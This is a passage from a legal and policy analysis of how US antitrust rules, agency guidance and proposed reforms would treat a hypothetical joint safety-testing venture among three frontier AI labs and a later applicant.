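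A broad version might state the venture's aim as "to promote the safe and beneficial development of AI". The public would learn almost nothing from this, and the labs might gain almost nothing, because it is about as vague as the conferees' example of an inadequate aim. Broad wording also can't protect excluded activities. If the labs wrote that they would "coordinate responsible deployment", the coordination would still be unprotected, and reporters could quote the alarming phrase.

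The two documents don't need the same level of detail. The labs could publish the general description above and put the particulars in the notification: the kinds of harm, the method of access, the form for incident reports and the rules about who sees a failed result. The agencies would read these particulars at once, and a plaintiff might eventually read them under a protective order, so the labs have good reason to describe the rules accurately and then follow them. If a lab promised to keep results away from its sales staff and didn't, the notification would be strong evidence against it.

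Some vagueness is useful because "serious harm", unlike a closed list, could cover a danger that nobody has thought of yet. If the labs began to test how models treat users in distress, they could argue that the phrase already covered this testing. But they would be wiser to add a sentence about it to their next letter, as MLCommons could do for AILuminate.

The labs might also choose to tell the public more than they need to, as they do in the draft notice by disclosing that competitors see one another's unreleased models. A reader may find that troubling, but a company that learned of it only through a lawsuit would find it much more troubling.

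### Which filing habits carry over

Regular filings like MLCommons's would suit the venture. With only three or four members, the labs are unlikely to forget to report a new one, but they are more likely to overlook a change in the work. Engineers who meet every week to discuss tests will eventually discuss other things, so every few months a lawyer should compare the notification with what the engineers are doing. That check would give the labs a basis for the usual statement that planned activity has not changed.

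A lab may develop models in one company, employ its researchers in another and sell through a third. A plaintiff can sue any of them, so the labs should have each participating company sign the agreement and should list it in the notification. They would need to file another notification after a merger.

The catch-all clause in the open-source notifications, which allows whatever other activities seem appropriate, is poorly suited to a venture between three frontier labs. "Other activities" might mean a conference for a foundation that maintains a programming language, but in the labs' notification the phrase would make a reader think of coordination on prices and release dates.

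The venture exists to examine unreleased products, so it cannot copy the Linux Foundation's ban on discussing them. It needs a narrower rule that lets testers discuss a model's behavior but not its price, customers or launch.

Openness is harder for the labs than for MLCommons, which admits almost anyone, or for an open-source project, which publishes its results. Outsiders have little reason to complain of exclusion from either. The labs can't give every applicant access to an unreleased model, and they shouldn't publish a working recipe for a pathogen test. But they can publish technical conditions for joining, such as security standards and the ability to run the tests, and admit any developer that meets them. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, takes a similar view in a comment that the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes. He would deny special protection to ventures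 whose access rules have no technical or investment-based justification.

If Dogwood met the conditions in February and the founders made it wait until June, it could say that they had used the time to repair their models while its own remained vulnerable. Even an accidental delay would raise more suspicion in a venture of three members than in one of hundreds, because each decision about a fourth member looks like a decision about a competitor.

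### Asking the government first

The government does not answer a notification. The labs can request an answer in two ways, and the agencies could also publish general rules.

| Route | What the labs get | Effect on private plaintiffs | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification under the Act | A limit on damages | They recover actual damages | Members' names and a general description |
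| Justice Department business review letter | A statement of whether the department now intends to sue | None | The request and the answer |
| FTC advisory opinion | The view of the FTC or its staff on the proposed conduct | None | The request and the opinion |
| New agency guidelines | General rules for judging joint work | None directly, though a court may find them persuasive | The whole text |

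The Justice Department can answer a business review request by saying that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. Felstead sees no legal obstacle to a request from frontier labs. He thinks they may have held off because a refusal to state its intentions would leave them more uncertain than before and newly worried about an investigation. Even a favorable letter states only the department's present intention, which can change.

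The other objection is timing. The department reviews proposed conduct, so the labs would have to ask before they began, and Schnabel and Crane complain in Just Security that answers often take months. Such a delay could push a safety test past the launch, when it is of limited use.

The labs could solve much of this by splitting the agreement. In January they would sign an agreement covering only the ordinary research (the test suite, the pooled results and voluntary access to models) and file a notification for it. They would leave the common threshold in a separate, unsigned draft and ask the department about it. Testing could continue while they waited, even if the answer took until the autumn, and they would lose only the draft if the answer was no.

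An FTC advisory opinion would serve a similar purpose, and the labs would gain little by asking both agencies the same question. Neither answer would stop Elm from suing or limit what it could recover.

The choice fits the view of Miller, a lawyer at V&E, that the existing routes differ in how much protection and oversight they bring. The labs can get modest protection quickly with almost no oversight, or they can ask the government to review their plans and wait for a more useful answer. If they want permission to hold models back, they need stronger protection. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) looks to state governments for that protection, but a program that only tests models has little need for state supervision.

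### The guidelines that disappeared

Until December 2024, the labs' lawyers could have started with the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000 to explain how they would judge joint work. The guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations the agencies would normally leave alone. One covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 percent of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it.

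The agencies withdrew the guidelines without offering a replacement. They said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements, did not reflect later developments in Sherman Act law, and failed to address technologies such as AI. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the FTC and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal.

Alder, Birch and Cedar might not have qualified anyway. Three leading labs could easily have more than 20 percent of the market, and there would probably not be three comparable efforts outside the venture. Felstead makes the same point about frontier labs in general. The guidelines would still have helped, because they applied the rule of reason to restrictions that were reasonably necessary to a genuine joint project. The Act already guarantees that rule for the venture's research, but the guidelines could have reassured the lawyers about the doubtful rows of the table.

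In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain. Several of the letters they received deal directly with AI.

### What the comment letters recommend

Some of the proposals depend on market share. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants the agencies to restore the 20 percent safety zone and add a 25 percent zone for research, with a two-year grace period modeled on European rules. This would help a group of small laboratories but do little for the companies whose models most need testing, unless the agencies defined the market very broadly.

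Other proposals would base protection on the type of activity, and these would help the venture more. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) asked for safe harbors that expressly cover AI benchmarking and evaluation, and information sharing on cybersecurity and misuse. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants a safe harbor for all AI safety and security work, including work on problems such as models that drift from their intended behavior. It also wants the agencies to update their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which covers items such as threat signatures and network addresses but does not adequately cover jailbreaks and poisoned data. The Mercatus Center lists four kinds of AI cooperation that deserve more certainty: standards and safety testing, early research, data center construction, and work on privacy technology.

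None of these groups wants to protect everything that labs might call safety. a16z would treat exchanges about future prices, output and innovation plans as highly suspect, and it would use market shares and measures of concentration to identify powerful firms. Its caution is unsurprising, since it invests in startups that compete with the largest labs. But its two recommendations conflict when the model being tested is unreleased. When Birch tests Alder's next model, it is evaluating a system, which a16z would protect, and also learning about Alder's innovation plans, which a16z would distrust. New guidance that adopted both recommendations would have to specify which one prevails, and the sensible answer would depend on who at Birch sees the results.

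ICLE also proposes that the agencies confirm that they will treat safety standards favorably under the rule of reason if the standards remain open and nondiscriminatory. That condition would push the labs toward admitting Dogwood promptly.

State attorneys general, by contrast, opposed bright-line safe harbors and preferred to look at each arrangement as a whole, though they asked for clearer guidance on when an exchange of information breaks the law, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*. Their opposition matters because federal guidelines would not stop them from suing. A cheap letter filed today would give the labs a protection that even the best guidelines could not, because detrebling applies when a state sues for damages under the Clayton Act.

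Practicing experts mostly want the old certainty back. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (July 2026) asked its panel what the new guidelines should address, and several members began with safe harbors. One said that bright lines make it much easier to advise clients. Another wanted to revive a 1996 policy on exchanges of price and cost information in health care, which lawyers in many other industries had relied on for almost three decades.

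### Felstead's proposals

Felstead's 2025 paper has the widest set of recommendations, and his March 2026 article repeats most of them more briefly. He recommends that Congress amend the Act or pass an exemption like the one for cybersecurity information. He also wants the agencies to write new guidelines with an express safe harbor for AI safety research. Failing that, they could issue a joint policy statement, or the Justice Department could invite labs to request business reviews.

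His proposed change to the Act concerns the last row of the table. Congress would allow members to restrict output if they could show that the restriction reduced a risk and had agreed to it through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. He would allow this only in response to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or dangerous ability. The labs could then require Alder to hold back a failing model and include that requirement in their notification.

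Felstead's amendment would be more moderate than the July bill, under which companies would owe either nothing or treble damages. A court would still weigh the agreement's effects on competition, and a losing venture with a valid notification would owe actual damages. Customers who lost money would have a remedy, and the labs could estimate their liability in advance. But courts would still find it hard to count safety as a benefit, and Congress would need to settle that too.

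The amendment would also not cover informal calls between researchers. As Felstead points out, the Act guarantees the rule of reason to people who are making or performing a contract. He therefore saw merit in a May 2025 draft from the Law Reform Institute that exempted exchanges of information and assistance about frontier model risks without requiring a contract. The amendment would be more useful for the three labs in the example, which have a contract.

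Felstead calls new legislation the cleanest solution and guidance the more immediate one. In March 2026 it was reasonable to expect guidance sooner, because the agencies had just opened their inquiry and Ferguson, who had opposed the withdrawal, led the FTC.

### Still no guidance

The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and a news search covering the months since June found no release. In November the Chamber's panel was still asking for guidance on AI, and one member doubted that today's agencies would handle it better than Congress.

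The September statements about slowing AI have probably made the agencies more wary. Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to let them agree to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His doubts concern limits on development, not shared testing, but a company that wants approval for shared testing now has to persuade officials who are thinking about those limits.

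Another senior American official was more open, saying that month that enforcers need to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they are a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A request for a business review would give them more information, as would a notification, which the Justice Department's staff would have to read closely enough to prepare a notice.
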